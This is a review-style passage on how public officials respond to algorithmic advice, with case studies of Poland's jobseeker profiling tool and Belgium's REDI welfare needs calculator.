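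*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, describes the effect of algorithmic advice in laboratory studies as modest. In one of these studies, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) found that participants changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases after seeing the advice. This figure probably understates their willingness to take the advice, since participants whose predictions already matched it had nothing to change. In another study, Green and Chen (2019) found that advice made participants more accurate, but still much less accurate than the algorithm alone.

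Differences between tasks may explain part of this. The Los Angeles caseworkers faced questions about detailed rules, and many knew too little to challenge a confident suggestion. A bank employee choosing between two borrowers has probably formed a view of what a good borrower looks like. People may defer to advice when they have no answer of their own but resist it when they feel competent to judge. However, wrong suggestions also greatly reduced accuracy on the easy questions, which most of the control group answered correctly. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers were not confident enough in their knowledge to override the chatbot. If so, deference depends on how sure people are of their answer, and they may be unsure even when it is right.

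*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) identifies the type of task and the level of automation as indicators of whether deference or aversion will dominate. It also cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased overreliance, while having to justify oneself to others reduced automation bias. In a welfare office, accountability probably helps only if officials must justify every decision, not just their overrides.

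Officials' prior beliefs also affect how they respond to advice. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock policing system. They varied whether the recommendation agreed with the officers' intuitive professional judgement and whether it included an explanation. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their judgement. Explanations had no effect on trust, which gives agencies reason to doubt that listing reasons on the screen will improve review.

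Officers who follow advice they already agree with reveal little about its influence, since they would have made the same choice without it. The finding about trust is more informative. If officers trust a system because its advice matches their own judgment, they are least likely to check it when both are wrong in the same way. An office whose staff share a prejudice found in the training data would then have very little protection against it, even if its caseworkers readily override recommendations that surprise them.

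### What an invented case leaves out

Participants in these experiments have no caseload waiting and no client who will lose income. They usually cannot ask for another document or use a workaround. These differences could bias the results in either direction. At work, people may take more care because a family's rent depends on the decision, or less because it is their thirtieth decision of the day. Almost 37 per cent of the Los Angeles caseworkers failed a demanding attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, partly because caseworkers also face competing demands on their attention at work. The results for those who passed pointed in the same direction as the main results.

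Vignette experiments also leave out supervisors, who can affect how caseworkers respond to advice. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a trial in Swiss job centres where 86 caseworkers saw predictions of how long some of their clients would stay unemployed. The predictions were meant to direct help to people at risk of long-term unemployment, but caseworkers put more effort into those expected to find work quickly. Arni and Körtner argue that a prediction gives supervisors a benchmark, so caseworkers concentrate on the clients for whom they would be blamed if the benchmark were missed. An experiment that recorded only whether caseworkers agreed with the prediction would not have detected this shift in effort.

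The design of an experiment can alter how much people rely on advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) includes a model in which a judge becomes more responsive to recommendations when a larger share of cases come with one. If caseworkers behave this way, an experiment that gives advice in half the cases will underestimate reliance in an agency where software scores everyone. The effect of advice may also change with repeated exposure, and *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes studies that measure this change from those that do not. The Los Angeles test took roughly half an hour, whereas a caseworker may use the same tool for years and see some of its mistakes appealed.

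Evidence from working agencies also gives reason to doubt that officials simply defer to algorithms. Child welfare workers were unlikely to change their decisions to match a risk score, according to *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*. *Better Together?* (2025) suggests that an algorithm shifted workers' attention to complementary information in a field experiment. Some officials may also stop consulting a tool. Use of the Los Angeles chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. The experiment that placed a suggestion beside every question could not have shown such a decline, because caseworkers saw the suggestions whether or not they wanted them.

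## A case study of one profiling tool in Poland's job centres

From May 2014 to June 2019, caseworkers in nearly 350 locally run job centres in Poland used the same computer questionnaire to profile registered jobseekers. The software recommended one of three profiles, and the caseworker accepted or changed it. Unlike participants in vignette experiments, these caseworkers had long queues, superiors who could see their overrides, and clients whose access to training depended on the result. Many were critical of the tool, but they seldom overrode it.

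The Ministry of Labour and Social Policy, which developed the tool, kept the scoring secret because it expected jobseekers to cheat if they knew how the scoring worked. Researchers can describe it in detail because internal documents leaked from the job centres and Fundacja Panoptykon, a digital rights organisation, took the ministry to court and won in 2016. The foundation had already published a report based on statistics from 100 offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people.

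Later studies drew on more evidence. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), combined the ministry's statistical reports with interviews and a 2019 survey of one randomly chosen caseworker in each of 190 offices. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur compared the algorithm with the law behind it and interviewed 12 people who had worked on the algorithm or the law.

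### From 24 answers to three profiles

The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software filled in eight of them from the office's records: age, sex, education, work experience, foreign languages, disability, time out of work, and past failures to cooperate, such as missing an appointment. The caseworker filled in the other 16 during an interview by choosing from fixed lists. Each answer scored 0 to 8 points, and more points meant lower "employability".

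The software added each score to one of two sums. "Distance from the labour market" covered obstacles such as little schooling or living in a remote place, and "readiness to enter or return to the labour market" covered motivation. The software then multiplied the sums by coefficients and compared the result with fixed cut-offs to recommend a profile.

| Profile | Help open to the jobseeker | First target share | Later target share | Actual share, 2015–2019 |
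|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (high employability) | Mainly job placement, with other help in "justified" cases | 20% | 15% | About 2% |
| II (average) | The full range, including training, internships and subsidised jobs | 60% | 70% | 63–68% |
| III (low) | Special programmes that few offices ran | 20% | 15% | 29–35% |

The ministry decided what share of jobseekers should fall into each category before anyone had analysed what they needed. Its statistician then used data from a pilot in 24 offices to adjust the formula until it produced those shares. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, the main reason was money. Before the reform, about 90 per cent of unemployed people belonged to a group with legal priority for help, but in 2011 fewer than 13 per cent received a place on a programme. The tool reduced the priority group to 60 per cent without a public decision to take priority away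 from anyone.

In 2015 the ministry changed the formula to produce a 15–70–15 split. It estimated that this would affect the classification of more than 10 per cent of unemployed people, or hundreds of thousands, even though their circumstances had not changed. A caseworker reviewing one of these cases could not have known that the recommendation depended on a quota.

The actual shares never matched the later targets. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, attributes the changing shares to economic recovery, since people who could easily find work left the register. She also reports that some jobseekers found the questionnaire online and gave answers that would put them in profile III, which cut them off from most programmes but let them keep their free health insurance without having to look for work.

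The points also had a weak basis. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues show that the designers repeatedly changed the points to raise Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers on a scale are related. A high alpha does not show that the scale predicts who will find work. The resulting scheme added 7 points for speaking no foreign language but only 2 for being out of work for 18 months. A caseworker in a town where nobody needs a foreign language would have had good reason to disagree with this weighting.

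The Polish tool was supposed to measure employability, a hidden quality that its designers never clearly defined or tested against anything outside the questionnaire. It did not predict who would find work, so agencies could not test it by waiting to see who did. Researchers can count overrides in Poland, but they cannot tell how many corrected a mistake, because nobody established which profile was right for each person.

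Ministry officials and staff from eight job centres had most of the discretion in designing the tool, whereas the theory of system-level bureaucracy predicts that programmers would have it. The officials and staff chose the questions and first scores through discussion, and the statistician joined later with a narrow task. They had a first version in January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the law that the tool was supposed to apply. Some of the designers thought the existing law was too generous to people who registered only for health insurance, and saw the algorithm as a way around it.

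### One jobseeker, two sets of answers

An invented case shows how much depended on the interview. A 52-year-old woman with lower-secondary education lives in a remote village, has been out of work for 26 months and speaks no foreign language. The table uses scores published in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* and by Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, on the assumption that omitted questions add no points.

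| Question | What she tells the caseworker | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, age, education, languages, time out of work | (Already on record) | 27 | 27 |
| Place of residence | A village far from employers | 5 | 5 |
| Main reason for registering | She needs health insurance and wants a job | 4 (insurance) | 0 (help finding work) |
| Chances of finding work | None around here unless the office finds something | 7 (the office should find her work) | 0 (she needs support) |
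| Job applications in the past month | None, because she asks employers in person | 4 (no) | 3 (not necessary) |
| Would take the minimum wage | Yes, if there is a bus home | 1 | 1 |
| When she could start | At once, if her sister can look after their mother | 8 (cannot tell) | 0 (immediately) |
| Would register if already insured | Perhaps | 4 (no) | 0 (yes) |
| Reason to work apart from income | To provide for her family | 1 | 1 |
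| **Total** | | **61** | **37** |

*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* gives the cut-offs as simple totals, with profile II starting above 22 points and profile III above 59. The coefficients that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur describe could change the result in a real case. On the simple totals, her recorded details alone put her in profile II. Under the strict reading, she moves to profile III and can no longer apply for an ordinary training course, while under the generous reading she stays in profile II and can apply but may not get a place.

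Neither caseworker lied. The form allowed only one main reason for registering, but the jobseeker had two, and it had no option for an answer that depended on her sister. She could not correct either caseworker's interpretation because the ministry told caseworkers to hide the questions and possible answers from jobseekers.

Suppose the caseworker who reached 61 points now thinks the woman deserves a chance at training. She can override the recommendation and write a justification, or she can change the woman's recorded main reason for registering from "health insurance" to "help finding work". That change lowers the total to 57, and the software recommends profile II. If the caseworker accepts this new recommendation, the record shows no disagreement.

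### How often caseworkers overrode the result

Caseworkers could accept a recommendation without explanation. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a caseworker who changed one had to justify the decision in the system, and a message highlighted in green reminded her that the software registered every change. The published override figures come from different periods and do not all measure the same thing.

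| Period | Finding | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| First half-year of profiling, 2014 | Caseworkers changed 0.58% of profiles | Ministry data, cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues |
| "Early statistics", no dates given | Just under 1 in 100 | AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* |
| Probably 2014 to the third quarter of 2016 | Below 4% | The 2022 article by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur |
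| 2019 | 58% of caseworkers usually or always corrected results they thought wrong | Survey in 190 offices by Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues |

The first two figures may well be the same statistic, rounded differently. The dates for the third are inferred from the ministry evaluations listed among the 2022 article's sources. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think it likely that overrides became more common after the first months. In November 2014 the ministry tried to encourage them, partly by adding a list of ready-made justifications. If overrides did increase, the list may have helped, but caseworkers may also have had more time because the rush to profile everyone already on the register had ended. The rate still stayed low, which suggests that the effort of writing a justification was not the main obstacle.

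The 2019 survey can be reconciled with the low override rates because it covered only results that caseworkers considered wrong. A caseworker who always corrects such results will still rarely override the tool if she seldom sees one or has adjusted the answers beforehand. Respondents may also have exaggerated their willingness to correct the computer.

In the survey, 9 per cent of caseworkers never corrected results they thought were wrong, and another 24 per cent usually did not. Automation bias cannot easily explain this, because these caseworkers let results stand that they already believed were wrong.

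The ministry, meanwhile, used the low override rate to defend the tool. In its statistical reports, it treated the absence of mass objections from job centre staff as a sign that the tool classified people well, although it acknowledged in the same reports that staff avoided making corrections. By this reasoning, a tool can appear more accurate simply because the agency has made overrides more unpleasant for staff.

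### Why caseworkers let results stand

The policy gave caseworkers little guidance on when to override the software. Under the law, a profile should suit the jobseeker's needs. A ministerial regulation listed 15 factors to consider, such as "readiness to adapt to labour market requirements", without specifying how much each one mattered. A caseworker who thought the software had weighed a factor wrongly therefore had no official weighting to cite.

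The ministry's handbook gave one ground for overriding the tool, a discrepancy between a jobseeker's attitude and their answers. This made caseworkers a check on dishonest clients more than on the software. The handbook covered a jobseeker who claimed to be eager for work and seemed not to be, but not a formula that gave too much weight to foreign languages.

The ministry described the tool as advice and left the final decision to staff, but it had introduced the tool partly to make decisions more uniform across offices it did not control, which had answered to local government since 2000. A caseworker who often used her power to override the tool would have worked against one of the ministry's main aims.

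The ministry could monitor overrides of the tool electronically, but it could not see whether a caseworker had asked every question or had ticked the nearest answer to save time. According to AlgorithmWatch, caseworkers feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned an override, though lack of time was the more common reason for not considering decisions in detail.

Caseworkers had little time for each profiling interview. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each caseworker responsible for helping them back to work. The average interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and most took no more than four in 2015. A caseworker who asks 16 questions in four minutes has 15 seconds for each question and answer, and no time to review the result. In one understaffed office, where an interview took about seven minutes, staff profiled 60 to 70 people a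 day, which amounts to seven to eight hours of interviews.

Managers also influenced caseworkers, according to the 2022 article by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, though its most vivid evidence concerns who received help rather than overrides. Job centres earned extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses, if more of their clients found work after a programme. One senior manager described telling staff to pick motivated people from profile I for training because they would improve the office's results. The law allowed this in justified cases, so the office could train these clients without changing their profiles.

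The same incentive probably discouraged overrides from profile III to profile II, since each would have added a client who was less likely to find work to the group competing for scarce places. Some caseworkers also welcomed profile III because it freed their time. One told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she no longer had to take care of these clients and could concentrate on people she was able to help. In her office, profile III clients might come in only twice a year, while people in profile II could have weekly appointments.

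Caseworkers could therefore criticise the tool and still find some of its results convenient. Flaszyńska describes a 2016 ministry survey that 327 offices answered. About 45 per cent said that profiling did not help them direct support better, and 21 per cent found it hard to say whether it was useful, which leaves about a third that apparently saw some benefit. Yet 80 per cent wanted the rules changed. Much of the criticism concerned the fixed list of help for each profile, not how the software sorted people.

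The review also lacked independence, because the caseworker checking the recommendation had supplied two thirds of the answers behind it a few minutes earlier. If she already had a profile in mind, she could fill in the form to produce it and would then have nothing to override. A caseworker with no view of her own got no new facts from the recommendation to help her form one.

### How offices differed

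According to an AlgorithmWatch article by the researcher Niklas, the computer effectively made the decision in many job centres, while in others staff treated its result as one part of a broader diagnosis. Some staff adjusted the profile to what the jobseeker wanted. In a separate piece for HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, Niklas concludes that the degree of automation depended above all on how users worked with the tool.

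The ministry's figures for the first half-year support the idea that offices had different habits. Nearly 52 per cent of the caseworkers who profiled jobseekers never changed a result, and in 32 per cent of offices nobody did. If this depended only on individual temperament, spread evenly around the country, about one in 700 offices with ten caseworkers would have no overrides, and about one in seven offices with three. Most offices must have had more than three caseworkers, because Poland had about two million registered jobseekers when work on the tool began, or nearly 6,000 per office. So caseworkers who never overrode a result were probably concentrated in certain offices. Managers, colleagues or the local mix of clients could all have produced this pattern, and the figures do not show which did.

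Offices and caseworkers also differed in how they filled in the questionnaire. In the 2019 survey, 82 per cent of caseworkers reworded questions in at least half of their interviews, and 62 per cent changed the order at least that often. Sixty-one per cent said that at least half of their interviews produced answers that were not on the list. There were no uniform instructions for handling such answers, so caseworkers worked out their own methods.

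The question about obstacles to finding work offered 22 answers, but homelessness was not one of them. One caseworker told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if a homeless client's main problem was the lack of an address, and poor "self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Another strategy was to look for a related problem on the list, such as poor health. Caseworkers could also make sure that the client ended up in profile III whatever the score.

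Only the last of these is clearly a workaround, if the caseworker changes answers to get the result. Ticking the nearest available answer is an attempt to use the form as intended. But all three depend on the caseworker's judgement, so two homeless people in the same situation could receive different scores if their caseworkers used different methods. The ministry reported in 2015 that the tool had greatly reduced variation in the criteria staff used. The tool gave staff the same form and formula, but no common method for filling in the form.

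A national case study like this is well suited to finding local causes, because every office had the same law and software. But that also means it cannot show how much the written justification or the green warning mattered, which would require a comparison with offices that did not have them. The change in November 2014 is only a rough substitute for that comparison. The study also cannot rank the four factors in *How Context Matters* by importance.

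Some of the findings should apply elsewhere, because staff who disagree with a tool have a reason to change the answers instead of overriding the result wherever an agency monitors overrides but not data entry. The size of the effect will vary. Poland combined a very high caseload with a crude questionnaire, and its lowest profile offered some jobseekers an advantage, so the 0.58 per cent figure is a poor guide to a well-staffed office with a better tool.

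### Abolition on a narrow ground

Poland's Supreme Audit Office criticised the tool in a 2019 report on the job centres. In most of the offices it inspected, jobseekers had trouble understanding some of the questions, and the suggested answers were open to interpretation. The auditors concluded that this could lead to unsuitable profiles. They also found that compulsory profiling denied people equal access to help and called it discriminatory. Women received an extra point because of their sex, and AlgorithmWatch reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. The auditors found that the lack of support prolonged unemployment for many people in that profile.

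By then Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had already undermined the tool for a different reason. The Commissioner for Human Rights had asked it to examine both the use of personal data and the lack of a proper way to challenge a profile. In a unanimous judgment on 6 June 2018, the Tribunal struck down the provision that let the minister decide by regulation how job centres determined profiles, because the constitution requires an act of parliament to set the rules for collecting personal information (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, 2018). The provision was to lapse 12 months after the judgment was published.

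The Tribunal rejected the complaint about appeals, holding that the constitution did not require a separate way to contest a profile. The minister had argued that an appeal body would have to assess a conversation that nobody had recorded. This was a fair point, but the lack of a record also meant that no outsider could check whether the caseworker had entered the right answers. A jobseeker could ask the office to profile her again, but that would have meant another interview with the same hidden questions.

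The ruling therefore did not settle whether the scoring was fair or whether caseworkers' review was genuine. Parliament could have kept the tool by writing the list of personal data into the statute. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out that this would not have removed the discrepancies between the algorithm and the law. For example, the questionnaire treated a willingness to work without a contract as a good sign, although labour law required a written contract.

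Parliament abolished profiling in an act of April 2019, and job centres stopped assigning profiles on 15 June. They could then offer any jobseeker any form of help that the law provided. Flaszyńska reports that the questionnaire remained available as an optional interview aid. The ministry later allowed caseworkers to type in answers that were not on the list and no longer required them to calculate a score, but it left the algorithm for the two scales unchanged.

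## A survey of one needs calculator in Belgian welfare agencies

Municipal welfare agencies in Belgium can choose whether to use a needs calculator, called REDI in French and REMI in Dutch, which estimates how much money a household lacks each month for a decent life. Researchers can therefore compare agencies that use the calculator with agencies that don't, which was impossible in Poland because every job centre had to use the profiling tool. Petroons and colleagues asked both kinds of agency what they would do for the same five invented clients.

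Each of Belgium's 581 municipalities has a welfare agency. Federal law sets the basic social assistance benefit, but the agency alone decides whether to add anything to it, such as a rent allowance, help with a medical bill or food vouchers. Some agencies have worked out clients' needs with a standard spreadsheet, while others have discussed each case at a team meeting.

### From a reference budget to a monthly shortfall

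A reference budget is the minimum that a household must spend to take part in society. CEBUD, a Belgian research centre on household budgets, developed REDI around 12 basic needs, including healthy food, hygiene, rest and social contact. Its researchers set the amounts using official guidelines, focus groups with citizens and shop prices. They adjust the budgets for inflation every six months and re-evaluate them every two and a half years. *REDI & Budgets de Référence* (2023), a set of slides by CEBUD and ESPRIst for agency staff, presents a reference budget as a lower limit, calculated for people who are in good health, manage money well, live in decent housing and use public transport.

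Many clients do not fit those assumptions, so REDI lets the caseworker adapt the budget. She enters the family's details and income, then goes through four groups of costs: fixed costs, living expenses, savings for future expenses, and additional costs. In each group she can keep the reference amount or enter what the client actually spends. The software subtracts the costs from the income, and a negative result is the monthly shortfall.

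One of the invented clients, Marc, is a single man of 52 who receives a social assistance benefit of €1,263. REDI calculates his shortfall as €260, which implies minimum costs of about €1,523. If that includes his actual rent of €612 and utility bills of €161, he needs about €750 for everything else.

CEBUD recommends that agencies pay the whole shortfall every month if their budget allows, instead of paying particular bills separately. The calculation can also reveal a benefit the client has never claimed, or an expense far above the reference amount, so a caseworker may be able to reduce the shortfall without paying anything.

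REDI takes account of local rents and the price of public transport, according to news.belgium.be's *Marché public concernant un soutien technique pour les CPAS* (2022), the government's announcement that it would offer the tool to every agency. A family in an expensive city could therefore receive more than a similar family in a village, even if both agencies apply the same standard.

### What the subsidy required

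The federal government wanted agencies and caseworkers to treat similar clients alike, but it had no authority over additional support, so it offered agencies money. *Proposition de loi conférant un ancrage structurel au financement de l'aide financière* (Reynaert and Vanpeborgh, 2023), a bill to make the funding permanent, describes a budget of €70 million for two ten-month periods, from May 2023 to the end of 2024. The government would reimburse in full the support that agencies granted with REDI, and about three quarters of the agencies signed up.

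To claim the money, an agency only had to use REDI for the clients it supported. It did not have to pay the shortfall, and its local settings could change the size of that shortfall. Fatima, another of the invented clients, has a 19-year-old son who earns about €700 a month. An agency that counts his earnings starts from a monthly income about €700 higher than an agency that ignores them does.

The budget would not have covered the full shortfall of many large families. Spread evenly over about 420 agencies and 20 months, €70 million is roughly €8,300 a month for each agency. That would be enough for fewer than six families like Valerie's, the case in which REDI changed the amount most.

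### What agencies would pay Valerie

Petroons and colleagues surveyed 344 agencies. Of these, 320 gave complete answers about the type of support for all five clients, and 263 of those 320 used REDI. One of the clients, Valerie, is a mother of four in her thirties who volunteers to take in stray cats, and her partner has a job. They pay €925 in rent, €230 for utilities, €120 for pets and €100 towards a rental deposit. REDI calculates their shortfall as €1,423.94 a month.

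Agencies that did not use the tool were almost evenly split among four responses to Valerie's case. Of these 57 agencies, 12 would give her nothing, 15 would help in kind, 16 would make a one-off payment and 14 would pay her monthly. Among agencies that used the tool, 46 per cent would pay her monthly, compared with 25 per cent of non-users.

Among agencies that would pay monthly support, users also offered more than non-users, an average of €428 compared with €197. If agencies that would pay nothing monthly are counted as zero, the averages are about €195 for users and €48 for non-users. Only 12 non-users named a monthly amount, so their €197 average is uncertain.

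Payments for this family were higher among REDI users and also varied much more, although the tool was meant to bring agencies closer together. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was 0.61 among non-users and 0.80 among users. In euros, the standard deviation was about €120 without REDI and about €340 with it, so among users, payments of €100 and €750 were both within one standard deviation of the average.

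| Client | REDI's shortfall | Average monthly grant, non-users | Average monthly grant, users | Users' grant as a share of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne, a student with medical bills | €417 | €238 | €251 | 60% |
| Valerie | €1,424 | €197 | €428 | 30% |
| Marc | €260 | €173 | €166 | 64% |

Too few non-users named an amount for Fatima or for Jens, a homeless bartender with debts, for a comparison. Of the other three, Valerie has by far the largest shortfall, but users would cover the smallest share of hers. Ceilings on payments could explain this. An agency that pays up to €500 would cover Marc's shortfall in full but only 35 per cent of Valerie's.

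Petroons and colleagues give the monthly income of Valerie's family as €2,190, but the separate amounts they list add up to €3,190. If the agencies saw one figure and the researchers entered the other into REDI, Valerie's benchmark could be wrong by €1,000. This would not affect the comparison between users and non-users, as long as both groups read the same description.

### Did the agencies become more alike?

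Harmonisation means that offices' decisions on similar cases vary less. Petroons and colleagues found what they call "half-hearted" harmonisation. Users of the calculator were not generally more likely than non-users to give support, but when they did give it, they were more likely to pay it monthly. The coefficient of variation for this choice was also lower among users in all five cases.

The coefficient of variation suits amounts of money but is misleading for a yes-or-no decision. Count each yes as 1 and each no as 0. If a share *p* of agencies say yes, the average is *p* and the standard deviation is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*). The coefficient is the standard deviation divided by the average, which is the square root of (1 − *p*)/*p*. It therefore falls as more agencies say yes, even when nearly all of them had previously said no and the change means they agree less.

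A better measure of disagreement is *p*(1 − *p*). It is zero when every agency makes the same decision and peaks at 0.25 when they split evenly. Doubling it gives the chance that two agencies picked at random would decide differently. The last column of the table is calculated from the published shares and does not appear in the study. All the figures cover only agencies that would give some kind of support. Figures for non-users come first, followed by those for users.

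| Client | Share paying monthly (*p*) | Coefficient of variation | Disagreement, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jens | 10% → 30% | 3.08 → 1.55 | 0.09 → 0.21 |
| Anne | 68% → 81% | 0.69 → 0.48 | 0.22 → 0.15 |
| Fatima | 46% → 61% | 1.10 → 0.81 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| Valerie | 31% → 56% | 1.50 → 0.89 | 0.21 → 0.25 |
| Marc | 56% → 60% | 0.90 → 0.82 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

Jens's case had the largest fall in the coefficient and the largest rise in disagreement. Among non-users that would help him, nine in ten would not pay him monthly. The chance that two agencies would decide differently was about 18 per cent among non-users and 42 per cent among users. Users also disagreed somewhat more than non-users about Valerie, clearly less about Anne, and almost equally about Fatima and Marc.

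The coefficient also depends on which answer counts as a yes. If the question about Valerie is whether an agency would *withhold* monthly support, the same answers give a coefficient that rises from 0.67 to 1.12.

Users also reported what they would have done before they adopted REDI. The coefficient again fell in all five cases. But the published shares, which this time include agencies that would give nothing, show a clear fall in disagreement only for Anne, from 0.25 to 0.17. Disagreement rose for Jens, Fatima and Valerie, and hardly changed for Marc.

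Reducing the decision to monthly support or none hides some differences between agencies. An agency that gives Valerie food vouchers and one that gives her nothing count as agreeing. If all four outcomes count separately (nothing, help in kind, a one-off payment and monthly support), the chance that two agencies would treat Valerie differently is about 75 per cent among non-users and 69 per cent among users. By this measure, users agreed slightly more than non-users about Valerie but still disagreed more about Jens. Anne's is the only case in which users agreed clearly more by every measure of the type of support.

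Anne's case probably differs because most agencies already favoured monthly support for her. A push towards monthly support increases agreement among agencies when most of them already pay it. When most do not, the same push first reduces agreement, which recovers only if most agencies eventually switch to monthly support. The disagreement over Jens could therefore give way to a new consensus, or it could last. The survey cannot show which, because it took place soon after most agencies adopted the tool.

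The coefficient of variation is a fair measure for amounts of money, and the results are mixed. Users agreed more than non-users about Marc's payment, less about Valerie's, and to a similar degree about Anne's. In the comparison with users' own earlier practice, the coefficient fell for Anne, Fatima and Marc and stayed at 0.84 for Valerie. Valerie's average payment rose from €272 to €369, so with the same coefficient, the standard deviation of her payments grew from about €230 to about €310.

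### Rules that agencies wrote for themselves

Much of the variation among users seems to come from decisions that agencies made before caseworkers assessed any clients. About four in five agencies that used REDI made agreements on how to use it. Petroons and colleagues analysed the policy documents of 86 of these agencies. The documents often specified which clients were eligible, which expenses to count and how much to pay when the tool showed a shortfall. Only 15 per cent adopted CEBUD's rule of paying the full shortfall, and none of CEBUD's recommendations appeared in a majority of the documents. Some documents required staff to use other tools or calculations to decide whether a client was in need.

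A ceiling of €400 would limit Valerie's payment to that amount even if the caseworker had checked every entry and agreed that she needed €1,424. Local ceilings likewise determined what the café worker received in offices A and B. In these cases, the caseworker controls very little beyond the data entry.

In Leuven, local rules covered who could apply and what they had to do. Eerstelijnszone (2024) describes a plan to introduce REDI in four phases. From July 2024 it would cover all clients already receiving guidance from the agency, and from January 2025 all applicants for financial support. Clients had to register for social housing with as few restrictions as possible on location and size. They also had to look for somewhere cheaper if their rent exceeded the Flemish guideline. Someone with the same shortfall in another town might have qualified a year earlier without having to look for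 a new home.

Brotcorne, Petroons and Wagener (2025), in *Vers une aide sociale plus équitable ?* ("Towards fairer social assistance?"), add that some agencies bypassed certain rules when entering data. The Polish workarounds were similar, but the Belgian agencies were fitting the tool to their existing practices and budgets. Some also kept using their old procedures alongside REDI, which preserved continuity but created considerably more paperwork.

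### Money that might not last

In 40 interviews at 20 agencies, Petroons and colleagues asked managers and frontline workers about local policy and discussed Fatima's case in depth. The subsidy was REDI's main attraction, and 80 per cent of users gave it as a reason for adopting the tool. Some respondents felt forced to take part, especially in municipalities with debts or other financial problems.

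The government reimbursed the payments, so an agency that paid the full shortfall in 2023 would not have had to use its own money, at least until it reached its fixed share of the subsidy. Yet Brotcorne and colleagues report that agencies as a whole did not use all the money available. The cost of payments during the scheme therefore cannot fully explain the ceilings.

Agencies worried about what would happen when the subsidy ended. Municipal funds normally cover additional support, so an agency that had paid Valerie €1,424 a month would have to continue at its own expense or stop paying. Managers thought it unjust to raise support only to withdraw it later. Some also feared lawsuits in which they would have to defend ending a payment that a supposedly neutral tool had shown the client needed. In these agencies, the calculation gave managers a reason to pay less, because documenting a need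 could oblige them to keep meeting it.

Agencies had good reason to be cautious about the funding. In January 2024, the associations of Belgium's municipalities (UVCW, Brulocalis and VVSG, 2024) wrote to political parties that the bill for permanent funding was premature and should wait for the evaluation of the pilot. A year later, *Analyse de l'accord du gouvernement fédéral* (2025), by the federation of Walloon welfare agencies (Fédération des CPAS), warned that additional support was not reimbursed and would fall entirely on local authorities. The federation expected many more applicants because a reform was about to limit unemployment benefits to two years. The Brussels Times' *Lower house approves second amendment to the 2026 budget* reports that the government has since had to add €210 million to the €300 million it had set aside to help agencies cope with that reform. This money is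 mainly for the basic benefit, but an agency under such pressure is unlikely to raise its voluntary payments.

Uncertainty about the government's intentions also made agencies cautious. REDI requires detailed data entry and combines data from many agencies. *Implementing the Right to a Decent Living Standard in Belgium* (Frederickx, Storms and Cornelis, 2022) presents the new data on people who seek help as one of the tool's advantages, but some staff saw the same data as a possible means of surveillance. According to Brotcorne and colleagues, neither social workers nor managers could say clearly who had access to the data or for what purpose, and some feared that the government would use REDI to reduce local autonomy.

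### Beliefs about what people should get

Some agencies would probably have paid less than the shortfall even with permanent funding, because they thought the amounts were too high. Respondents told Petroons and colleagues that generous support would discourage people from working and that the gap between the minimum wage and welfare should be larger. Others objected to "granting a blank check" without conditions or control over how clients spent the money.

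Social workers also compared the payments with their own wages. Brotcorne and colleagues report that several called REDI's amounts "indecent" given their own financial difficulties. A caseworker who feels this way may be reluctant to argue against a ceiling set by her managers.

The concern about work incentives does not fit the survey answers particularly well. Marc left his job because of stress and lives on a benefit, yet users would cover 64 per cent of his shortfall on average. Jens already has a job, but only 19 per cent of users would pay him monthly. Agencies may have reacted to his debts or to his not having a home of his own. Valerie's partner also works, though agencies might reply that Valerie does not and that the full payment would give the family far more than one minimum wage. The survey had no questions about the reasons for individual decisions, so the beliefs managers described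 in interviews may not be the ones behind these answers.

Staff also doubted the calculation. Some called REDI a "black box" because they did not know how its criteria were chosen, although it follows explicit rules. For example, they questioned the smaller food budget for women, which is based on lower calorie needs.

The existing study cannot show whether uncertainty about funding or beliefs about fair amounts matters more in agencies' use of ceilings. Researchers could test this by guaranteeing permanent funding to a random selection of agencies and seeing whether they dropped their ceilings. If they did, uncertainty was the main obstacle; if not, beliefs would be the more likely cause. Both explanations operate at the level of the agency and, together with the variety of local rules, fit the continuation thesis better than the curtailment thesis.

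### How far the comparison can be trusted

Agencies chose whether to adopt REDI, so users may already have differed from non-users before adopting it. Ghent may be an example. In *Mondelinge vraag van raadslid Anita De Winter*, a question to a city council committee, De Winter (2023) recalls that the city's agency had introduced its own additional support system, based partly on a budget standard, because statutory benefits were too low for people to participate in society. Such an agency would probably have been generous to Valerie without federal encouragement.

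The recalled decisions allow a rough check for self-selection. Among users who described their earlier practice, 37 per cent said they would have paid Valerie monthly before they had REDI, compared with 25 per cent of non-users. More than half of the 21-point gap between users and non-users may therefore have existed before the tool arrived. For Anne, only 56 per cent of later users would have paid monthly, compared with 63 per cent of non-users. Self-selection could thus exaggerate REDI's effect in Valerie's case and hide part of it in Anne's.

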